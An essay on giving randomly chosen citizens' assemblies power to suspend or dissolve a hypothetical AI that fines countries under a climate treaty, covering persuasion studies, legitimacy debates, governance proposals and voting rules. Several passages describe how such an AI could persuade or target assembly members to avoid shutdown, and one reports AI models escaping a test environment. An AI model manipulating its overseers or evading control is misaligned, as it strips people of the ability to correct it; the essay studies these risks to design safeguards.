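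All the members of the treaty assembly would hear the same testimony from the AI. If they heard nothing else, their discussions would resemble those of the groups in the experiment whose members had all read the same article, and would probably give little protection. They need to hear a competing account of the evidence before they start talking. But the two articles in the experiment were about equally strong, and a human critic's reply may be weaker than a governing AI's case.

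One newer study comes closer to this situation. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people discussed economic growth and the environment with a chatbot, and then with a person. After talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 59% changed their stated position, compared with 31% after a balanced chatbot and 33% after one that always agreed. The researchers measured these changes before the conversation with the person, so the figures don't show whether that conversation undid them.

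The chatbots did seem to affect how people talked afterwards with the human partner, a research assistant who followed a script and disagreed with everyone at first. People who had talked to the agreeable chatbot expressed agreement with this partner in 49% of exchanges, compared with 31% for those who had talked to the disagreeing one. An AI that flattered members could therefore make them less willing to challenge one another, though this was a small study of students and used an old model, GPT-3.5.

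Discussion can also spread an AI's influence. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment in which people heard a persuasive argument with an AI agent as a fellow listener, and changed their minds more when the agent appeared to be won over than when it did not. In an assembly, the first few members to accept the AI's explanation might have a similar effect on the rest.

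Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, included AI agents in a group of people. Over 40 rounds, random pairs of participants described the same abstract shape and saw each other's descriptions. People at first avoided wording they thought came from an AI, but gradually adopted it as it became common. When agents made up a third of the group, they supplied 61% of the words in its final shared vocabulary. Describing shapes has little in common with judging a government body, and nobody in the game had a reason to resist the AI's wording. The result is still a good reason to keep AI systems out of members' small groups. It also suggests that members may stop being wary of the AI's arguments once they hear them from other members.

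Facilitators could reduce these effects by asking members to write down their own view of the evidence before each discussion. They could also avoid early shows of hands, since everybody would see which way the group was moving.

### Is a small group easier to protect?

Supporters of citizens' juries sometimes argue that a small group is easier to shield from manipulation than a whole electorate. Organisers can control what a hundred people are told at a hearing, give them time to think and have someone argue the other side, which nobody can do for millions of voters.

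However, a small group is also easier to study. A campaign has to win over 400,000 people to change 1% of the votes in an electorate of 40 million. If 55 of the treaty assembly's 101 members favour halting the AI, it has to change only five minds to keep running. With so few people to persuade, the AI could put a great deal of effort into each one. In the 2025 experiments, one training method had a model write at least 12 replies and a second model pick the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9. *Artificial Influence* (2023) compares the technique to choosing the best speech from a team of speechwriters. An AI with a good profile of each member could use this technique to rehearse the whole hearing.

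The small group still seems the better choice, as long as the AI can reach its members only through the formal hearing. Summoning members late, as courts do with jurors, would leave the AI little time to study them. But protection begins only when somebody becomes a member. By then, the person may have spent years reading news about the AI's successes, some of it written by the AI or its operator. A lottery can't correct for influence that has already reached the whole population.

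### Rules for hearing the AI

The simplest precaution is to accept only written testimony from the AI. In the 2025 experiments, conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word statement written by AI. The statement still had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, so this rule helps but is far from enough. It also keeps members from pressing the AI when an answer is evasive. They could preserve some of the value of cross-examination by sending written questions and waiting a few days for replies.

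A length limit would probably do more, because it would remove much of the AI's advantage in volume and give auditors time to check what it says. If checking a claim takes two hours, a team can check 12 claims in three working days, but 37 would take more than nine. Many of the claims would concern the AI's own records, so the auditors would need access to those records as well as public sources. But some true explanations are long. If the formula for fines depends on 30 features of a country's fuel trade, a 500-word summary could be misleading even if every sentence is accurate.

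A human advocate could present the AI's case instead, much as a lawyer speaks for a defendant. The advocate would still rely on the AI for facts and arguments, but would probably not become as persuasive as the AI. Coaching from the AI improved the elite debaters by only about one point, which could have been chance. However, an advocate may misunderstand a technical explanation or argue it badly, and the members would then suspend the AI because of the advocate's mistakes. Human advocates can sway people too. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports that a video of a human advocate for immigration and conversations with a chatbot both still had an effect five weeks later.

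Rival AI systems would be a better match for the treaty AI's speed and knowledge. A rival could search the records for cases that contradict the testimony more thoroughly than any human team could. But if both systems try to win, the members could face twice as many claims, and the 2025 results suggest that more of them would be false. The rival's developer might also hope to take over the contract. Asking the rival to check specific claims and publish its evidence would be safer than asking it to argue for suspension.

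A rival AI could also help members who disagree with the majority. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an AI devil's advocate for groups in which some people have more power than others. According to Song and colleagues, earlier research found that such systems made minority views more prominent. In their own experiment, however, people placed less trust in the chatbot that opposed them than in the others, so assembly members might dismiss an AI whose job was to disagree.

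Any of these rules would fail if the AI could reach members privately. The treaty could forbid the AI to contact them, but at home they might ask an assistant built on the same model to explain the case. In the study by Song and colleagues, a few minutes with a chatbot changed many people's positions. Members could hand in their phones during sessions and agree not to discuss the case with any AI between sessions. Enforcing that agreement would mean keeping them away from home for weeks, which would exclude many parents and carers and make the assembly less representative.

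The organisers should keep a complete record of every exchange between the AI and the assembly. Auditors could then look for false statements or flattery, and a later assembly could check whether the AI had kept its promises. But the record could also help train a more persuasive AI, especially if it showed which arguments had changed members' minds. For a similar reason, the UK AI Security Institute does not share most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments. The assembly could keep votes and opinion surveys separate from the transcripts and forbid the operator to train on any of them, though outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the operator had obeyed.

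Waiting between the testimony and the vote would let some of the AI's influence fade. If the treaty AI stayed suspended in the meantime, it could not issue more unfair fines. But people forget good explanations along with misleading ones. In the 2026 experiments, the human persuaders' effect faded at least as fast as the AI's, so the critics would need to repeat their case just before the vote.

The voting rule can also compensate for persuasion. Suppose the testimony has raised each member's chance of voting to keep the AI from 45% to 55%. If the AI needs only a simple majority of the 101 votes to continue, it has an 84% chance of being kept. If it needs 60 votes, its chance falls to about 21%. The 60-vote rule would also usually remove an AI that deserved its 55% support, but it would keep one with 70% support about 99% of the time.

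### The cost of not listening

Every restriction on the AI's testimony may also keep out a true argument for leaving the AI alone. Suppose an assembly hears 100 complaints, of which 20 are justified. If it never hears from the AI, it wrongly suspends the AI in 24 of the 80 unjustified cases and misses two of the 20 real faults. If it hears the AI without restrictions, it wrongly suspends the AI in only eight cases but misses eight real faults. With the testimony, the assembly makes 16 mistakes instead of 26, but it misses four times as many faults.

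With these numbers, unrestricted testimony is worth having unless a missed fault does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a mistaken suspension. A missed fault may well do that much more harm if the suspension lasts a month, since countries can pay delayed fines later, while an undetected fault might continue for years. The members could reasonably order a one-month suspension on the auditors' evidence and a short written reply from the AI. Dissolution is permanent, so before voting on it they should hear the AI's full case, have time to check it, and hear from opponents who have the resources to answer it.

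## By what right would the assembly decide for everyone else?

Even if the members resist every attempt to mislead them, billions of people who did not choose them will have to live with their decision. Supporters of sortition think a fair lottery can give an assembly the right to decide, because everyone has the same chance of a seat and the members resemble the wider population. Critics answer that an equal chance of ruling other people is a poor substitute for a vote. Their objection is stronger against an assembly that makes laws than against one that can only correct an AI on grounds known in advance.

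### The case for rule by lottery

Anyone may stand for election, but money, connections and confidence strongly influence who wins. Hélène Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020) argues that lotteries are more inclusive for this reason. Under a lottery, a cleaner has the same chance of making law as a surgeon. Landemore would combine randomly chosen assemblies with crowdsourcing, according to newDemocracy's *Politics Without Politicians* (2020), so that people without a seat could still contribute ideas. Her 2026 book, also called *Politics Without Politicians*, develops this into a full policy proposal. According to a review by democracy.community, she objects that elections attract ambitious people who want control over others and so produce leaders unlike the public.

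In *Open Democracy*, Landemore argues that a legitimate assembly needs authorisation by a majority as well as equal access. Voters could give that authorisation by approving the whole system in a referendum.

Alexander Guerrero's *Lottocracy* (2024) has the most detailed design. Each of his 20 single-issue legislatures would have 450 members, with 150 new ones joining every year. Greene (2026), in a review also titled *Lottocracy*, reports that Guerrero puts a person's lifetime chance of serving at roughly 12%. Guerrero considers this a more meaningful opportunity than the tiny chance that one vote will change an election result. But the 20 legislatures would take in only 3,000 Americans a year, or fewer than 200,000 over 60 years, so nearly all of the 12% must come from other bodies.

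A world assembly could not offer anything similar. If 100 new members served every year for 60 years, there would be 6,000 seats for about six billion adults, or about a one-in-a-million chance for each. That is too small to be a meaningful opportunity to take part, so the case for a world assembly has to rest on the fairness of the draw and on the members' resemblance to other people.

Voters can remove a politician but not an assembly member. Guerrero thinks this matters less than it seems, because modern policy is too complex for voters to hold politicians to account anyway (Equality by Lot's *Alexander Guerrero* (2014) summarises this early version of his argument). His point applies well to a governing AI, since voters who can't tell whether the treaty AI is working can't sensibly punish a minister for keeping it. Guerrero also thinks assembly members can be morally answerable to the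 people their decisions affect, even if voters can't remove them. Greene replies that the threat of removal often makes officials take their moral duties seriously.

Guerrero compares people chosen by lot to the few unhurt survivors of a plane crash, who must decide for the injured. They owe their position to nobody, so they are free to do what seems best. This is a good argument for letting an assembly suspend the treaty AI when there is no time to ask anyone else. It is a weaker argument for letting it dissolve the AI, because the unhurt should stop deciding for the injured once the injured can speak for themselves.

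### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks binding assemblies would make a country less democratic, even if they made better decisions. Supporters describe an assembly as a mirror, because its members resemble the population, and as a filter, because learning and discussion improve the members' opinions. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) argues that supporters can't rely on both claims.

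If the assembly should decide because its members' opinions are better informed, another group might have a stronger claim, such as a panel of experts, or an assembly that added knowledgeable foreigners and excluded anyone with a bias, as courts do with jurors. If uninformed opinions deserve so little weight, it is also hard to see why ordinary voters should choose a government.

Deliberation weakens the alternative argument that the assembly should decide because its members are like everyone else. Members resemble the public when they arrive, but the sessions are meant to change what they think. At America in One Room, many Republicans changed their minds about immigration within days and could no longer claim to speak for Republicans at home. Lafont calls it "usurpation" when members whose views have changed present their decision as the voice of the people.

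She also doubts that an assembly's resemblance to the population gives any particular person a reason to trust its result. If 60 of 100 members vote to dissolve the treaty AI, someone at home can't tell which side they would have taken had they been as well informed. If the assembly mirrors a divided population, it must also include many people whose values that person rejects.

*Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) calls obedience under these conditions politically blind deference. For Lafont, people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect a decision to match what they would have chosen after thinking about it with the relevant information. Her example is a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin. She doesn't think free, revocable consent solves the problem, since citizens who authorised a dictator would not be living in a democracy just because they could change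 their minds.

Lafont's definition also covers referendums. Someone who loses one has to obey people with different values, and she agrees that accepting a decision only because a majority of citizens made it is equally blind. She defends a system in which the losers can keep arguing, go to court and try to persuade everyone else. So an assembly would not have to satisfy every citizen to meet her standard, but it would have to leave people some way to influence and contest what it does.

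Lafont also has a practical worry. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed that a commission including ordinary citizens should oversee criminal sentencing, because politicians exploit public anger after a horrific crime. Lafont replies that most Europeans are hard to win over to the death penalty because their societies have already settled the argument. A commission that bypassed the public would leave voters as easy to stir up as before. Similarly, if an assembly dissolved the treaty AI on evidence that most people never heard, a politician could campaign to bring it back, and many voters would know of no reason to refuse.

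### Is an equal chance the same as equal power?

Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati extended this criticism in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024). According to Pénigaud de Mourgues's review, *The Oasis and the Mirage*, they argue that a lottery equalises only the probability that someone will "exercise unilateral power over others". In an election, all citizens exercise power together, by choosing between programmes that limit what their representatives can do until the next vote. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* makes the similar point that under Guerrero's system, about 99.997% of Americans would have no direct influence over policy at any given time.

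Lafont and Urbinati also accuse supporters of sortition of thinking like populists. A populist leader claims to embody the people and therefore sees no need to consult them. Someone who believes that 100 members embody humanity might likewise see no need to consult everyone else.

Pénigaud de Mourgues finds this comparison unfair, since nobody claims that others should obey them because they are like those others. He thinks an assembly could get its authority only from the public's consent, and would have to justify its decisions to keep it. He observed the French conventions on climate and end-of-life care. In a questionnaire, most of the climate convention's members said they represented themselves or people like them.

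But some of what he saw supports Lafont. Members arrived feeling they had a right to be heard because they were ordinary, but soon based that right on what they had learned. By the end, the members of the climate convention distrusted the general public even more than they distrusted the government. People who feel this way could easily decide that the public's objections to their vote on an AI didn't matter.

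Most of this dispute is about assemblies that would make laws, but an assembly with override power over the treaty AI could not write climate policy. The AI is also unelected, and people subject to its fines may have no idea what it will decide next, so by Lafont's own definition they may already be deferring to it blindly. Her objection is therefore a reason to prefer elected politicians or a referendum to an assembly, but not a reason to leave the AI in charge of its own future. Dissolving the AI would return power to the public, but it could also end enforcement of the emissions treaty, and people on low-lying islands might consider that a far worse imposition than the fines.

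### Asking voters or parliaments to confirm

One way to answer Lafont is to let the public confirm the assembly's decision, as Irish voters did on abortion. But she points out that voters who haven't followed the assembly's work will either rely on the uninformed opinions it was supposed to improve or defer blindly to its recommendation.

When voters copy the assembly, the result can also hide what people think. Suppose 60% of voters have studied the case and oppose dissolving the treaty AI by 55% to 45%. The other 40% know nothing about it and follow the assembly, which recommends dissolution. The referendum then passes with 67% of the vote, although most of those who studied the case opposed it.

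A referendum would give everyone a vote, and an irreversible decision can wait for one if the AI stays suspended in the meantime. But a referendum would reopen the decision to persuasion on a scale no organiser could supervise. The AI's operator could campaign for months among people who had never heard the auditors' evidence. Also, no existing authority could hold the vote in every country.

Elected politicians could confirm the assembly's decision instead. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) answers Lafont by proposing that any lawmaking body chosen by lot share power with an elected one, so that the public can examine a proposal before it becomes law. For the treaty AI, this would mean a vote in national parliaments. If every parliament had to agree, a single government that benefited from the AI could block the decision. Elected politicians would have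 a say but no veto if they could only send the decision back to the assembly once, with their objections.

### Could an assembly work like a court?

Courts also bind people who never voted for the judges. Lafont accepts this, and in 2017 she conceded that binding assemblies might share power with institutions such as the judiciary without making the system less democratic. Her concession matters here because reviewing an AI's conduct is closer to a court's work than to a parliament's.

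Her defence of courts depends on the reasons they publish. The losing side can find weak points in a judgment and use them to reopen the argument. After a secret ballot, the losers have only the vote count to work with.

An assembly could publish its reasons without revealing how anyone voted, but Pénigaud de Mourgues found that members of the French conventions often struggled to explain why they had changed their minds. They quickly forgot their reasons, or risked inventing them afterwards. Staff would probably write the explanation instead, and it might describe their own reasoning better than the members'. Members could reduce this risk by recording their reasons at each stage and voting on the final text line by line. Published reasons also help the losing side less when the decision is permanent. If people later proved the treaty AI innocent, they could clear its name but would need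 a new agreement to reinstate it.

A limited mandate would help more. The treaty could allow dissolution only if the AI had deceived its auditors, or had broken the same limit again after a correction. Anyone could read those grounds beforehand and have some idea how a case would go, so they would be accepting the result less blindly. A vague ground, such as "acting against the interests of humanity", would leave the members free to decide almost anything. The assembly's authority could also expire after ten years unless the countries renewed it, although Lafont would still object to how it used that authority in the meantime.

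Germany's Constitutional Court has a power that resembles dissolution. It can permanently ban a political party that seeks to destroy the democratic order, and it banned two in the 1950s. The constitution lists the grounds, a ban needs a two-thirds majority, and the court has to explain its decision. Elected politicians choose the judges, which gives the court an indirect link to voters that an assembly chosen by lot would lack. But the example shows that a democracy can let an unelected body permanently end an institution under strict conditions.

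### Would people accept the result?

Lafont warns that surveys can't settle whether an assembly has the right to decide, since people may accept a bad arrangement or reject a good one. Public acceptance still matters, because officials are more likely to carry out a decision the public supports.

In 2020, James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien reported a survey on whether people saw assembly members as "like them". Those who did were significantly more likely to accept the assembly's overall decision, even after the researchers controlled for whether they liked it. Respondents also wanted the assembly to include people from the opposing camp. Lafont objects that "like me" has several meanings. Respondents felt close to members as ordinary citizens when comparing them with politicians, but on a particular issue they also wanted enough members who shared the relevant trait. In a vote on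 the treaty AI, people in heavily fined states might therefore accept the result more readily if they knew members from similar states had taken part.

In *Scaling Up*, Germann and colleagues (2022) tested experimentally how people react to decisions they dislike. Participants thought the process was fairer, and were more willing to accept the decision, if an assembly had been involved. The benefit largely disappeared when politicians had ignored the assembly's advice. Perceived legitimacy also rose considerably when voters made the final decision in a referendum instead of leaving it to parliament.

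Ignoring an assembly may be worse than not calling one. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) ran an online experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Political support tended to be higher than after an ordinary decision by politicians when the government adopted all of an assembly's recommendations, and lower when it adopted none. This suggests governments should not call an assembly on an AI unless they intend to follow it.

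People may not want assemblies to have the last word. Saskia Goldberg and André Bächtiger showed about 2,000 people in Germany descriptions of imaginary citizens' forums that differed in size, powers, level of agreement and other features. Respondents generally preferred forums that advised politicians to forums that made binding decisions. They also judged a forum more favourably when they liked its recommendation. People may want politicians to follow good advice and still want those politicians, whom they can vote out, to be able to refuse it.

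Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2023) surveyed people in 15 Western European countries and found that those hostile to political elites were among the most supportive of citizens' assemblies. But support also depended on whether people expected an assembly to produce the policies they wanted. People who welcome an assembly because they distrust politicians could therefore turn against it if it votes to keep an AI they oppose.

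All these studies asked people about assemblies, mostly imaginary ones, that could not end an institution. Pénigaud de Mourgues thinks nobody can yet say how the public would respond to binding decisions from a randomly chosen assembly. The treaty countries could find out more by first giving an assembly the power to order short suspensions, since a hostile reaction to these would do less damage.

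### Authority without a world electorate

Michigan's voters created their redistricting commission in a referendum, so its members can point to a majority that authorised the lottery. A world assembly would have no such majority, because humanity has no common constitution, electoral roll or parliament that could hold a referendum. The assembly therefore couldn't directly meet Landemore's requirement of majority authorisation, and adding up national referendums would leave out everyone whose government refused to hold one.

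Supporters of a world lottery can argue that it at least favours no state, because no government would appoint or veto members. The United States disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals court by blocking the appointment of new judges until, in December 2019, too few were left to hear a case. That tactic would not work against a lottery, which has no appointments to block, although governments could still stop their citizens from taking part.

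But a lottery that treats people equally can't treat states equally. With seats in proportion to population, China and India would together have more than a third of the members, whereas in the UN General Assembly they have two votes out of 193. A small state that has paid heavy fines might well prefer the General Assembly, and could fairly complain that the lottery favours the largest countries.

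Governments would probably insist that only states can authorise such a body, and international law mostly supports this, because a treaty generally binds only the states that accept it. The claim is much weaker as a theory of democracy. Some of the governments that would sign for their people have never won a free election. Even in democracies, Lafont complains, the executive often negotiates international agreements in secret, under pressure from lobbyists, while most citizens don't know what is at stake. She thinks assemblies could do the most for democracy in such negotiations, by identifying decisions the public needs to know about and publicising them. She would have them start a public debate rather than make the decision.

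Both claims can be partly right, because the lottery determines who sits in the assembly and the states decide what powers it has. In the treaty case, the states would already have authorised the AI to fine them. If their consent is enough to give an AI that power, it is also enough to let an assembly take it away. A government that accepted the AI's fines but called the assembly illegitimate would need to explain why the same signatures authorised the AI but not the assembly.

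Some governments would avoid this question by staying out of the climate treaty. The treaty could require every member to accept the assembly along with the AI, much as the International Criminal Court's statute forbids states to join with reservations. China, India, Russia and the United States have never joined that court. If they refused to join the treaty for a similar reason, it would not cover the four largest national emitters.

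The remaining countries could still draw an assembly from their own populations and authorise it to dissolve the AI they had appointed. Its members would have a reasonable claim to decide for the people of those countries, but not to speak for humanity. If a country outside the treaty was running its own copy of the AI, the assembly would have no right to shut that copy down.

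## Which powers over AI have been proposed for assemblies, and could they be used in time?

Most proposals for citizens' assemblies on AI would let ordinary people help write the rules for AI systems. None of those below would let an assembly dissolve an AI that already governs. A newly drawn assembly would need months to decide anything, and a standing one probably days, so somebody else would have to handle an emergency that unfolds in hours.

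### How much power would move?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) grades assemblies and similar bodies by how much power an existing authority, such as a company or a government, hands over to them. Its Democracy Levels run from L0 to L5 and were inspired by the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The levels apply to the treaty AI as follows.

| Level | Who decides | Example |
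|---|---|---|
| L0 | The authority alone | Treaty officials set a cap on fines |
| L1 | The authority, after an assembly's advice | An assembly recommends a cap, and officials write the rule |
| L2 | An assembly, unless the authority amends or vetoes the decision under a fixed procedure | An assembly writes the cap, and officials have a limited veto |
| L3 | An assembly, with no veto | The assembly's cap takes effect |
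| L4 | An assembly that starts work automatically under a set condition | An assembly meets whenever auditors find an error rate above 5% |
| L5 | Assemblies and other bodies that also decide when and how to use assemblies | Assemblies can change the 5% trigger |

Override power needs at least L3, because officials who can veto a suspension make the final decision on it. It also needs L4, because otherwise officials could protect the AI by never calling the assembly. The French climate convention was at L1, despite what Macron's promise suggested, while Michigan's commission is at L4 because the census triggers its work.

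Even at L3, a decision binds only if it is technically and legally feasible, so the operator of the treaty AI might avoid a shutdown by claiming that nobody can safely switch it off. Ovadya and colleagues would leave judgments of feasibility to a process agreed beforehand. For the treaty AI, that process should have a short deadline and involve engineers who don't work for the operator.

A higher level isn't always better, since it can bind people to a poor decision. Ovadya and colleagues would first check that members are informed and representative, that the process can withstand manipulation, and that the authority can bind itself. The 2021 Global Assembly would have failed that check because some hosts recruited their friends.

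### The proposals, from least power to most

Landemore's plan of August 2026 would reach the most people but transfer the least power. In its first stage, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators. In the last and slowest stage, local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

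The result would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce. Landemore expects anyone who refuses to take part to lose something, such as access to joint safety research or to chips. But the assembly would control neither, so the governments and companies that do would decide whether to withhold them, which puts the plan at L1.

The first stage is fast because AI companies already have users to question. Landemore points out that Anthropic once questioned nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries in a single week. She also admits that AI models are not neutral summarisers, and cites an *Economist* investigation that found the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person surveyed.

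In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang proposed that the UN commission a global assembly on the limits of AI. Local assemblies would then write specific policies. Landemore still prefers a slower process centred on assemblies if there is time. The faster process would be less independent, because AI companies would run the first consultation on what their own products may do.

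*The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* objects that proposals for public input at OpenAI would be binding only if the company chose to make them so. It argues that real democracy involves a struggle over power and resources, which these proposals leave out. The same objection applies to Landemore's first stage.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, ask how rival countries could slow AI development together. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which the hunters can catch the stag only if all keep their posts, and a hunter leaves to chase a hare only when he stops trusting the others. Rivals therefore need assurance, which requires verification and a witness that every side believes. Evaluators who work with the AI companies and use the companies' own definitions of risk can't reassure a rival government. Landemore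 and Tang think a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments could help slow the race.

The stag hunt argument depends on each country preferring a shared slowdown to winning. If one country would rather have the lead, assurance that the others are slowing down makes racing more attractive to it. The argument alone also doesn't justify override power, because a witness needs access and credibility but not the power to give orders.

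Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* describes four parallel juries on advanced AI, covering safety, the economy, rights and the global commons. A fifth jury would settle conflicts between them, and a public record would cover every hearing, vote and expert briefing. Vergne doesn't say whether the juries' decisions would bind anyone, so his plan doesn't clearly fit any one level. If the safety jury voted to suspend the treaty AI and the economic jury voted to keep it running, the fifth jury would hold the override power.

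Kevin Frazier's plan, which Tech Policy Press published in June 2026, would give an assembly some leverage over AI developers through federal purchasing. A council of 100 Americans would choose three model constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and the public. A public submission would need 100,000 signatures. Federal agencies would then buy only AI models whose developers had adopted one of the three. Members would serve two years, and the next council could keep, amend or replace their choices.

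For federal buyers, this is roughly L4, because a new council takes up the question every two years whether or not officials want it to. AI companies could still refuse by giving up federal contracts, though Frazier expects few to do so. The operator of a governing AI would find it harder to refuse, since the contract to govern may be its whole business.

The most ambitious plan comes from One Project, an organisation co-founded by Asana co-founder Justin Rosenstein. *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes a Global AI Assembly (GAIA), modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Citizens' assemblies would set binding goals and red lines for AI, and a technical body that answers to them would turn these into enforceable standards. This plan is at least L3, but One Project overstates the precedents by describing the French climate convention's recommendations as binding.

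None of these proposals gives an assembly the power to dissolve a governing AI. GAIA's red lines come closest, because an AI that crossed one would break a binding rule, but One Project doesn't say an assembly could then end the AI's role. This omission is understandable, since the proposals mostly concern companies and their products. Rost provides for dissolution, but by human institutions in general rather than assemblies in particular.

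### Matching the power to the task

The August 2026 essay *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* separates four tasks: stating values, diagnosing an incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing conduct afterwards. It recommends assemblies for stating values and reviewing conduct. How much power an assembly should have also depends on the task.

An assembly that states values can work slowly, because nobody is waiting for it to stop anything. Its members could decide how large a fine the treaty AI may impose, or how many wrongful fines they would accept to catch one more country that cheats. L3 seems reasonable here, because everyone can read the rule before it applies to them.

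L1 is enough for diagnosis, which the essay leaves to specialists. Members can question the specialists and ask for a second opinion, but they can't establish by vote why a formula went wrong.

In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had helped to set in advance. Limits written for foreseen events may leave officials helpless in an unforeseen one, while permission to do "whatever is necessary" would not limit them. It would be better to list the permitted actions than the possible emergencies, because there are far fewer actions to list. For example, auditors could be allowed to stop all new fines for 14 days, whatever the cause, but not to rewrite the AI's instructions.

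Reviewing conduct suits an assembly because members judge whether people kept to norms that everyone shares. The essay discusses institutions, but with a governing AI, members would need to review both the AI's decisions and those of the officials who used the emergency powers or failed to. This review should be at L4, with a fixed date and the power to order corrections. Otherwise its verdict could have as little effect as the poor mark the French members gave their government.

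One Project divides the work in a similar way. Its assembly sets the framework and its technical body acts "at operational speed", much as the military carries out missions without Congress approving each one. But the technical body would be the first to interpret every red line. If it decided that heavier fines for small states were fair, the assembly might not hear about them until the next review. Small states should be able to complain directly to the assembly's members.

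### Months, days and hours

One Project claims that an assembly can produce policy "in weeks", and Vergne claims that panels can reconvene very quickly. Assemblies set up from scratch have taken longer. The French climate convention, Vergne's own example, met for only seven long weekends, but these were spread over almost nine months.

If the treaty AI issues ten unfair fines a week, it would issue about 190 during 12 weeks of preparation and the OECD's average of 6.6 weeks of meetings. A full-scale assembly's meetings run for an average of 47 weeks, which would raise the total to about 590.

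A standing assembly would save most of this time if its members were already trained. They might need a day to gather online, three days to receive the auditors' evidence and the AI's written reply, and a weekend to decide. That is about a week, long enough for ten unfair fines. Nobody has tested a worldwide assembly at this speed, so the estimate could easily be too optimistic.

But a permanent institution doesn't always have members on call. East Belgium draws a new panel for each subject. Brussels regularly holds assemblies of 45 citizens and 15 members of parliament, according to Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026). A permanent world assembly would still be slow if it seated newcomers for every complaint. Frazier's council is a better model, because members would finish a three-month briefing before their two-year term began. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI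 Standards and Innovation, could then call them back if AI systems outgrew the constitutions. Members of an assembly with override power should be able to call a meeting themselves.

A duty panel of 15 members, drawn by lot from the standing assembly each week, could meet sooner than the full assembly if its members agreed to be on call at any hour. If each member has a 60% chance of being right about whether the AI has a fault, the panel's majority is right 79% of the time, compared with 98% for 101 members. The panel's accuracy is good enough for extending or lifting a short suspension, but for little else.

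Even a duty panel would be too slow for some incidents, and others may go unnoticed at first, leaving the panel with nothing to act on. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) recounts how OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an operator took ten days to notice that its AI had done something like this, an assembly's ability to meet within an hour would help little.

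Slowing the AI down may help more than speeding up the assembly. The treaty could let the AI issue two fines a day without a human signature, and require the money to be held for 90 days before anyone spends it. A fault that nobody noticed for ten days would then produce at most 20 fines, all refundable. The limit would have to be in the payment system, where the AI could not change it. It would do little harm, because countries rarely need to be fined urgently. The same limit would be useless for an AI that balances an electricity grid, since it has to make decisions within seconds. Such an AI needs automatic cut-offs and human operators who can take over at once.

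For the treaty AI, auditors could stop new fines within minutes, the standing assembly could confirm or lift the suspension within two weeks, and a longer inquiry could decide on permanent changes. The auditors' suspension should expire after 14 days unless the assembly extends it. Without that rule, the auditors could effectively dissolve the AI by declaring one emergency after another.

### Override or renewal?

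Under the override rule described so far, the AI continues unless the assembly votes to stop it. Under scheduled renewal, which Rost favours, the AI's mandate ends on a fixed date unless humans agree to extend it. Ovadya and colleagues mention a similar limit for assemblies, whose binding authority could last for two years or until a particular event. The treaty could limit the AI's authority in the same way.

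An assembly with an odd number of members reaches the same result under both rules if every member votes and a simple majority decides. The results can differ when the vote needs a larger majority, members abstain, or no vote takes place.

| Situation | Override | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Members cannot reach the required majority | The AI stays | The AI's mandate ends |
| The AI persuades enough members to support it | The AI stays | The AI stays |
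| Somebody prevents the assembly from meeting | The AI stays | The AI's mandate ends |

Renewal therefore protects people against a deadlock but not against a persuasive AI, although it does make persuasion harder. In an assembly of 100 where any decision takes 60 votes, the AI needs 41 members on its side to block an override but 60 to win renewal.

The drawback of renewal is that a deadlock can remove an AI that works well. Suppose that in 100 reviews the AI is faulty ten times, and that the assembly deadlocks in 20% of both the faulty and the sound cases and judges the rest correctly. Override would leave two faulty AIs in office. Renewal would remove all ten faulty AIs, but also 18 sound ones. Renewal is therefore better than override only if leaving a faulty AI in place does more than nine times as much harm as removing a sound one.

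It might for some AIs, since a faulty AI that commands weapons could do irreparable damage before the next review. For the treaty AI, the ratio is probably lower, because countries can get their money back. Losing a sound AI could also do harm if governments had come to depend on it. Emissions might rise while nobody checked them, and countries that had kept to the treaty might stop complying.

Dependence on the AI would also change how members vote. If refusing renewal would end a service people need, members may renew an AI they believe is faulty, making the vote a formality. Having humans decide one case in twenty would preserve their skills but would not keep enough inspectors to replace the AI. With 500 cases a year and five cases per inspector, replacing it would take 100 inspectors, while the one-in-twenty rule would employ only five. The treaty countries would have to pay for a larger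 reserve of inspectors, or the AI's mandate would have to end in stages. For example, it could lose the power to issue new fines immediately but spend six more months handing over its records and open cases.

Frequent renewal reviews catch faults sooner but make it more likely that a deadlock will end a good AI's mandate. If a fault can appear at any time, the next review comes one year later on average when reviews are held every two years, and two and a half years later when they are held every five. But if each review has a 5% chance of deadlock, a good AI has about a 23% chance of losing its mandate within ten years under two-year terms, and about a 10% chance under five-year terms.

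A second assembly could reduce that risk. After a deadlock, the AI would stay suspended while newly drawn members heard the case, and its mandate would end only if they failed to agree too. If the two deadlocks were independent, the chance of the mandate ending this way would fall from 5% to 0.25%. In practice, both deadlocks would often have the same cause, such as a population evenly divided about the AI.

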